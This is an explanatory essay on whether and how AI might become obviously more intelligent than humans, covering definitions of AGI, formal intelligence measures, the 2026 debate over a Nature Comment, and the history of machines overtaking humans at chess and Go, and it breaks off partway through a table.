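# Will AI become obviously more intelligent than humans, and what would the transition look like?

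## What is predicted, and what "obviously" would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Since the first electronic computers, some AI researchers have expected machines to become more intelligent than people. A stronger version of this prediction adds that the difference will become obvious to everyone. AI work would first become indistinguishable from human work, then better, and eventually so much better that people no longer see any point in arguing about whether the machines are "really" intelligent.

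Someone could accept part of this and reject the rest. A program might write letters that pass for a person's but never write better ones. Another might beat every human at its job without settling the argument about whether it is intelligent. That argument ends only if people notice something and agree on what they have noticed, so predicting its end is partly a prediction about people. Whether AI will exceed human ability and whether people will see and agree that it has are therefore separate questions, and a good answer to one may be a poor guide to the other.

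### Where the prediction comes from

The idea of a machine that nobody can tell from a person goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This is a modest standard, since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

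Turing also made a forecast about language. He thought that by the end of the century educated opinion would have shifted so far that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is close to the idea of an argument that simply stops. The forecast is slightly odd in a paper that opens by calling it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" with a Gallup poll, but it is consistent with Turing's view that the original question, whether machines can think, was too meaningless to discuss. He could expect people to stop disputing that question without anyone having answered it.

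Turing also saw that a machine might think well but lose his game because it thinks so differently from a person. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once, because his slow and faulty arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine that is far better than people at something has to hide that ability to pass as one of them. In one of the paper's specimen exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and then answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. AI therefore need not go through a period of being indistinguishable from humans as it improves. On some tasks, a system may go from plainly worse than people to plainly better with hardly any time in between.

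In the 1950 paper, Turing hoped only that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". The statistician I. J. Good went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

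Neither man wrote much in these papers about how long machines would stay near the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed that in a 2015 talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER). He said most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten or Albert Einstein at the other. For AI, he thought it more accurate to picture a long and expensive climb from nothing to a mouse, then to a chimpanzee, then to the village idiot, with Witten only moments later. "The train doesn't stop at humanville station," he said. If that is right, AI work and human work would look alike only briefly. Bostrom was offering a picture rather than a measurement, but the distance between a novice and the best human on a given task can be measured.

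*Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the argument over whether AI is smarter than humans might develop. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. The page describes a starting point at which AIs are "clearly dumber than humans" and a later one at which the answer is "It depends on what you ask the AI to do." It puts the world of summer 2025 perhaps halfway between the two. It then describes a time when people have stopped arguing, either because AIs are so clearly and generally smarter than any human or because there are no people left.

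They give no dates. The remaining distance might take only somewhat larger systems, they write, or one new algorithmic idea, or four, and nobody knows which. They also don't expect anyone to notice the moment when AI reaches human level. Computers didn't start playing chess at a human level on any particular day, but they were certainly past that point by the time they could easily beat the world champion. If other abilities follow the same pattern, people would recognize that AI had passed human level only afterwards, when the gap was large.

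### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it caught on in the following decade among researchers who wanted to discuss competence across many domains. Nearly every part of this definition can be made stricter or looser. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models for his newsletter, One Useful Thing, used a fairly strict version in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which requires AI to be as good as most human experts, but only at intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs.

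Others use the term AGI without defining it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that the meaning of this once technical term has shifted. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that AGI has or has not arrived unless they know whose definition it uses.

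Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. This wording follows Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. In the If Anyone Builds It companion, Yudkowsky and Soares also require that real groups of humans be unable to compete with a superintelligence in any domain of practical importance. They use "superhuman AI" for a lower level, at which AI beats the most competent individuals overall but may still lose to them at a few tasks. Under the stricter definition, a system that outperformed every individual biologist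 would not be superintelligent if biologists working together could still outperform it.

A system has uneven abilities when it is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. Many writers call this "jagged". In a current example, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, and called it "Jagged AGI" because many tasks still had important parts that it did much worse than people. As long as abilities stay uneven, whether AI is more intelligent than humans depends on the task, and each side of the argument can give true examples.

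A checkable task is one whose result somebody can confirm reliably and with little effort, such as a formal proof or a program with good tests. Two of Mollick's trials of Fable differ in how easily they can be checked. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Anyone can press the keys to find out whether that worked. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The plan may look good on the first day, but the result takes a year to come in, and luck will have played some part in it.

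Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described an extreme form in which a "seed AI" rewrites itself in ever faster cycles and reaches superintelligence within weeks or even hours. He allowed that the transition might be gradual and involve many systems. The speed matters a lot to whether AI's greater intelligence would be obvious, because a debate about it that would take ten years to die down could not do so in a week.

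### Three meanings of "obvious"

Someone who predicts that AI will be "obviously" smarter than humans may mean that a fair comparison would show a clear gap, that experts would agree there is one, or that ordinary people would see it without being told.

A fair comparison is the hardest of these to set up. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a wide range of tricky tasks on which the AI does better than the most competent humans. Some researchers doubt that such a comparison makes sense. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) that intelligence has many dimensions, and that humans, fish and bacteria are each intelligent along different ones. He called whether an AI is smarter or dumber than any of them "a silly question". *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* companion,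 answers this kind of objection with the example of two siblings. It says that nobody can tell which is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but that it becomes rather silly to insist they are equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

That reply works when the count is lopsided, but it doesn't help much when the count is closer, because the verdict then depends on who drew up the list of tasks. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Axios that the problems also have to be completely new, and that a problem does not count if the AI has data from humans solving roughly the same one. This condition would be hard for many tests to meet.

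Even when AI clearly outperforms humans, experts may not agree on what that means. In chess, the standard example, nobody disputes that programs play far better than the world champion, but specialists have not concluded that a chess program is more intelligent than a grandmaster. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued, according to Scientific American, that people redefine "real intelligence" each time a machine masters a skill they had counted as part of it, and then dismiss that skill as mechanical. A more charitable explanation is that chess needs less general intelligence than people had assumed.

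Even when experts agree, other people may know of it only from the news. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Even if every specialist in the field comes to accept the proof, hardly anyone else could follow the argument, let alone judge how good a mind it took to find it, so most people would have to take the specialists' word.

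Prominent figures in AI also disagreed about what the announcement meant. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) adds that Musk's post neither named the model nor offered specific evidence. Neither man made his case by Bostrom's definition, because one proof, however great, does not cover "practically every field", and driving a car is probably not an intellectual field.

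Ordinary people can also be convinced when experts are not. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT felt to them "generally dumber in some deep sense than a human". They acknowledged that some people would dispute this because it talks, holds deep emotional conversations and solves advanced math problems. Such people form their view without relying on benchmarks or experts. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) sides with Turing in arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. On his view, these users have the important part right. Someone who cares about the fair comparison can answer that fluent, warm conversation might lead people to overrate a machine.

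The world may also have to deal with AI before all the experts agree that it is intelligent. Johnson reports for the University of California that four academics in San Diego have argued in an invited *Nature* Comment that AGI is already here, and that many of their colleagues disagree. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry.

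Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a fair comparison would show a gap between AI and humans: machines' record in games, blind comparisons of AI and human work, test scores, research mathematics, and the performance of deployed systems. Experiments on human judges bear on whether anyone would notice the gap. Models of AI speeding up AI research, and people's forecasts, bear on how fast the gap might open, and so on how long people would have to argue about it.

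## Whether the dispute over defining intelligence would stop mattering

Researchers have defined intelligence in ways that can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, so a gap between AI and humans under one definition may vanish under another. Even if AI became much more capable, it would come out ahead under only some of these definitions. People who predict that the dispute will end are assuming that AI would come out ahead under all of them, so nobody would need to choose.

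### Three ways to put a number on intelligence

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays out for a win. Their formula is:

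Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, represented by the rule that gives the probability of its next action after everything that has happened so far. μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

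The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so one that takes 13 bits counts for an eighth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so in effect they already reward people for using Occam's razor.

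By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence. It does superbly in one environment and badly in nearly all others, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They also wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for handling the human senses. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

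François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. A developer can buy any amount of skill at a given task, he argues, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know about in advance. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts this as a ratio:

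intelligence = speed of acquiring a skill ÷ (experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it)

Chollet also takes into account how hard it is to generalize from the practice material to the new situations. In his formal set-up, a system practices on a task, gets feedback, and produces a program for that task. The program then faces new situations without the system's help. Chollet measures skill by how well the program does, and intelligence by how little the system needed to produce it. To compare machines and people fairly, he wants both to start from the knowledge infants seem to be born with, namely a basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. That rules out tests that use language or chess, which people have to learn. He claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the only true one.

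Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, stay closest to the ordinary IQ test. For them AGI is AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results, and give each ability 10 points. They applied the scheme to two OpenAI models, both of which newer ones have since overtaken:

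| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A system that scored 90 overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that made it useless for a lot of work. They also concede that other weights would be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same criticism, that adding up the scores lets great strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Researchers were still using the ten abilities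 in November 2026, but not always all of them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces them to two dimensions, neither of which includes vision or hearing.

### The dominance argument

Suppose an AI and a person each do three tasks, and later the AI gets better at the third:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
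|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 61 |
| Human | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Improved AI | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 88 |

With equal weights, the original AI wins by 75 to 70. If someone thinks the third task matters most and gives it a weight of 60 per cent, the human wins by 74 to 61. If tasks 1 and 2 always share the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips when the weight of task 3 passes about 41 per cent. Two people who set that weight at 35 and 45 per cent would disagree about who is smarter, even though they agree on every score and neither has made a mistake.

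The improved AI leads by 35, 20 and 5 points. Any weighted average of those leads is between 5 and 35, so no choice of weights can put the human ahead. This is called dominance, which means that one party does at least as well on every task and better on some. The human also can't come out ahead under any other formula in which doing better on a task never lowers the total, such as multiplying the scores or counting only the worst one.

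In the AGI scores above, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4. It did at least as well on all ten abilities and better on seven, so people who accept the scores can't rank GPT-4 higher, however they weight the abilities. But the same table could never show an AI dominating humans, because full marks represent a highly proficient, well-educated adult, and a machine far beyond that level would still get only 10 out of 10.

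A single task on which humans lead is enough to break dominance, but an AI could fall slightly short of dominance without reopening much of the argument. Suppose it leads by 20 points on 999 tasks and trails by 40 on the last one. The human comes out ahead only if that one task gets more than a third of the total weight. Weighting it so heavily would look like special pleading unless there were a good reason, for instance if the task were remembering what happened yesterday and most jobs depended on it.

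Dominance would also make disputes about Legg and Hutter's formula matter less. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, which determines every weight in the formula. If an AI collected more reward than a person in every environment, it would rank higher whether or not the weights came from the razor.

No agent can do best in every conceivable environment, however, and one of Legg and Hutter's own examples shows why. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note he says yes to. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Someone could set a similar trap for any agent. The dominance argument therefore has to be about tasks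 that people care about, and someone has to choose those tasks. Anyone who dislikes the result can ask for one more task, and whether that request is fair is again a matter of judgment.

### Definitions that scores cannot satisfy

The dominance argument only covers definitions that add up performance. A dispute in early 2026 showed how many people don't accept such a definition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) declared AGI already here in a *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." They ask for both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the Comment at length in *Is Artificial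 General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They say we should judge machines as we judge other people, by conversation and problem-solving, since we never look inside anyone's head to check for understanding.

Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November would be a candidate for the third, if it holds up.) They think the best large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because hardly any humans reach it. As Chen put it, "insofar as individual humans possess general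 intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Chen and colleagues answer objections based on most of the criteria that a higher test score would not settle, including learning efficiency. Language models need vastly more data than children do to learn a concept. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. Chollet disagrees and would call the faster learner more intelligent if both had the same start and put in the same hours each year. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the difference in data is so enormous that a baby must recognize patterns in a way that a language model does not.

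Experiments can at least inform this disagreement. Researchers can give a person and a machine the same unfamiliar puzzle and the same amount of practice, then see who masters it sooner. This is roughly the idea behind Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. A machine that won all such contests would outperform people at learning as well as at skill. A strict follower of Chollet could still object that a model trained on much of the internet had an advantage from the start. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that such a test may measure a knack for one class of puzzle. It also warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

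Embodiment is harder to test with a contest. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, alongside language, as requirements for humanity's greatest achievements, and attributes chatbots' present limits to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. The *Nature* Comment counters that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. In comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that the Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, some of which involves controlling a body. Will Conner objected that those who insist on embodiment mostly mean that a mind must respond to feedback from its surroundings, and that Hawking was embodied, unlike a brain in a vat.

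The dominance argument still holds under Story's version, because physical tasks can be added to the list and robots may one day do well at them. But if intelligence requires a body, no score could make a bodiless program intelligent. People disagree about autonomy in a similar way. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner wanted an argument that intelligence doesn't require forming one's own goals, and the comparison does not provide one.

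The deepest disagreement is about understanding. The philosopher John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that a system may appear intelligent without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a gigantic look-up table of questions and answers that could pass Turing's test. Legg and Hutter answered both in 2007. If an agent does well across a huge range of environments, they wrote, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They argued that their formula for intelligence already captures understanding if it affects performance, and that otherwise understanding has no bearing on their goal of building powerful machines. They said the same about consciousness, without denying that it exists. That position is sensible for an engineer but less satisfying to someone asking how we ought to treat such a machine, since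 whether it can suffer might matter a great deal even if it didn't affect any score.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, holds that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but would be foolish to rely on a glance after hearing that people had worked hard to make convincing fakes. We know that a computer did not grow up or go to school, and Maudlin thinks we should take that into account. When another commenter asked whether a machine could ever do so well that Maudlin would count it as intelligent on its results alone, he replied, "No, of course not." A wider gap in performance would therefore not end the argument for him, although a discovery about how brains or language models work presumably could.

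Even that would not persuade the philosopher Feser (2026), who argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the *Nature* definition assumes its conclusion. If "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence, the definition is circular. He also considers it too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as "a yellow metal" would not rule out pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. He considers skill at mathematics or language a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Computers, he argues, respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks cannot be real magic however good they get, because the methods are ordinary.

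The circularity objection seems the weaker one. Chen and colleagues could drop the word "cognitive" and list the tasks, and they do name several kinds. The pyrite objection is harder to answer, because they treat intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, which their critics deny. But Feser's premise that computers are designed only to mimic intelligence has the same problem, since it would not persuade anyone who thinks that doing all these tasks well enough is intelligence.

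A reader commenting on Feser's post asked whether any behavior requires intelligence and so will always be beyond computers. The post doesn't name one. If Feser did name one, future systems could prove him wrong by doing it. If there is none, knowing that AI lacks intelligence in his sense doesn't help us predict what it will be able to do, and he could agree with an engineer about every practical consequence of a new system while refusing to call it intelligent.

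Other critics objected to the Comment's question. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to it more than to the argument, and notes that the *Nature* authors shift from general intelligence to AGI. They also assume that humans have general intelligence and that Turing would have agreed. Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, doubted that Turing would have. Turing had a precise notion of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can, but it is not clear that he thought anything similar was true of intelligence.

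### The AI effect

The habit Hofstadter described, of discounting a skill once a machine has mastered it, is usually called the AI effect. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, gives some examples. It suggests that people in 1974 would probably not have said anyone could play chess without intelligence. After Deep Blue won, people said chess was just a game with well-defined rules. When IBM's Watson beat the champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, people dismissed it as a parlor trick. Legg and Hutter give the older example that memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but turned out to be trivial for machines.

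Some of this is legitimate learning. People who play chess brilliantly can usually do many other things well, so chess looked like good evidence of general ability. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play brilliantly without those other abilities. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Deep Blue's narrowness was a good reason, unrelated to protecting human pride, to think less of chess as a test.

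People are biased when they hold machines to a standard they would never apply to each other. Critics have complained that AI is poor at reasoning about cause and effect. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* replies that baseball announcers will say a player can't handle pressure after watching him bat ten times in the playoffs, and nobody concludes that the announcers lack intelligence.

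The same post revisits a 2021 magazine article that listed four things AI couldn't do: use common sense, learn continuously, understand cause and effect, and reason ethically. By 2024, ChatGPT got common-sense questions mostly right and could handle simple questions about causes. How well it did on ethics depended on whose ethics it was judged by. It still could not learn continuously, and in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero points for storing new long-term memories. A critic who demanded continuous learning in both 2021 and 2025 could not fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. The accusation would be fair if AI met the demand and the critic then replaced it with a new one without explaining what the old test had failed to measure.

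The AI effect also depends on there being things that machines can't yet do. If AI came to dominate, nobody could point to another unsolved task, and those who still denied that it was intelligent would have to appeal to bodies, understanding or consciousness, as Maudlin and Feser already do. Alternatively, the meaning of "intelligent" might change. The blog post compares the word with "water", which people used long before they knew any chemistry and whose boundaries are still vague. It argues that speakers settle by convention what such words cover, usually according to what is useful.

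### The AGI clause

For several years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI to support its attempt to build AGI. In OpenAI's charter, the term means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Under a revised agreement of October 2025, according to Scientific American, Microsoft kept the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI said it had reached AGI, a claim that a panel of experts would have had to verify. Microsoft would also have had rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032.

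The panel would have faced every problem described above while two very large companies waited for the result. The charter doesn't specify which work counts as economically valuable, how much of it is "most", or which humans the system has to outperform. The two companies had reportedly also considered a simpler test that would have been easy to check, whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that as a measure of intelligence, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

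On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that they said would bring greater predictability. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the agreement replaces the AGI clause with fixed dates. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The license is no longer exclusive and no longer depends on a judgment about whether AGI has arrived.

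## How machines passed humans in games, and how wide the human range is

Games avoid most of the disputes over definitions. Chess players agree on who won, can play the same opponent repeatedly, and have kept records of their results. If machines have become obviously better than people at anything, the history of games should show how it happened and how long people kept doubting it.

### Chess

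The first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and seems to have played about as well as a beginner. Ten years later Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, beat a tournament player of average strength. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the best program of the day 3½–1½, but in December 1989 he lost 4–0 to the program Deep Thought.

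The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in November 1988. At the end of that year Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, said that Larsen was strong, "But a computer will never beat Karpov or me," referring to Anatoly Karpov, his predecessor as champion (Internet Chess Club, 2025). In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match against Kasparov, who recovered to win 4–2. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The score was level after five games, but Kasparov blundered early in the sixth. He said he was tired and unhappy with the IBM team's conduct.

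Humans could still compete after that. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a program that ran on ordinary commercial computers. Kasparov drew two more matches against programs in 2003. The results became one-sided in 2005, when a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5½–½. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came on November 21 of that year, when the former champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz at the end of 2006, and in the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, said "the science is done" and saw no point in another match.

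When machines became better than people at chess depends on what counts as better. Most people would say 1997, but Deep Blue's win in a single match did not make it the stronger player overall, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The paper suggests 2006 instead, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Kasparov thought the contests were interesting only between 1994 and 2004. "The computers quickly went from too weak to too strong," he wrote in an essay quoted in Juul's *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010).

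For some years people could still contribute to the best chess by working with machines. Kasparov introduced this kind of play in 1998, and the human-machine teams later became known as centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded, in a passage that HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* reproduces, that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to "a strong computer alone". This suggests that people might always have something useful to add.

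The evidence that human-computer teams played better chess than computers alone was mixed even at the time. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves that teams and unaided computers had played from 2005 to 2008. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of average error. In 2017 an unaided program won a tournament open to both, and the best team came third.

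In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, declared the end of the era of centaurs, teams of a human and chess programs. According to the blog's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human in a centaur had mostly decided which program to trust when several disagreed. By 2024 a program was doing that, choosing among up to ten others. If the teams ever had an edge, they had lost it about a decade after machines overtook the best unaided human.

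### What a rating gap looks like from outside

The rating system explains why people could still argue about chess in 1997 but not in 2020. The Elo system gives every player a number. If the stronger player's number is higher by D, the formula for the score that player can expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 400 points, for example, gives 1/(1 + 10^(−1)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The table also shows how often a six-game match would mislead someone who knew nothing else about the players. For simplicity, it assumes that no game is drawn and that the games are independent.

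| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score per game | Weaker player wins the match | Match ends 3–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 13% | 24% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3% | 12% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09% | 1% |
| 800 | 0.99 | about 1 in 7 million | 0.002% |

With a gap of 100 points, the weaker player would win or tie the match 37 per cent of the time. With a gap of 400 points this would happen about once in 80 matches, and with 800 points about once in 50,000. Drawn games are common between strong players and would make upsets rarer, but the pattern would be the same. People can also detect a small gap over more games. Over 100 games, a player 100 points weaker would come out ahead less than 1 per cent of the time.

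In 2006 Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's, which gives an expected score of 0.57, an advantage too small to detect in a handful of games. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, while the highest rating any human had ever reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At that gap of 676 rating points, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about two points in a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs and people against other people. Handicap games are another way to gauge the gap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started every game without one of its knights.

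### Go

In Go, programs passed through the top of the human range much more quickly. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. That October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke.

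Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was better than Ke, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, also for AI Impacts, compares Ke with AlphaGo Zero indirectly. AlphaGo Zero scored 89 per cent against the program that beat Ke, which implies that it was about 363 Elo points stronger than that program. Ke would have had to be stronger by the same margin to equal AlphaGo Zero, yet he had just lost to the program three times in a row. Grace concludes that 2017 is a reasonable date for when AI passed the best human players.

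Anyone who doubted in October 2015 that a machine could challenge the best Go players was proved wrong within two years. The change was slower in chess. Nine years passed between Deep Thought's win over Larsen and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, and matches between top players and computers continued for almost another decade.

### How long the whole crossing took

The human range is the span of performance from a novice to the best human at a task. For each task, AI Impacts looked for the year machines first performed like a beginner and the year they first passed the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) covers the game Americans call checkers. For ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, AI Impacts (2020) used people with no training for the task as the bottom of the range and people with training as the top.

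| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
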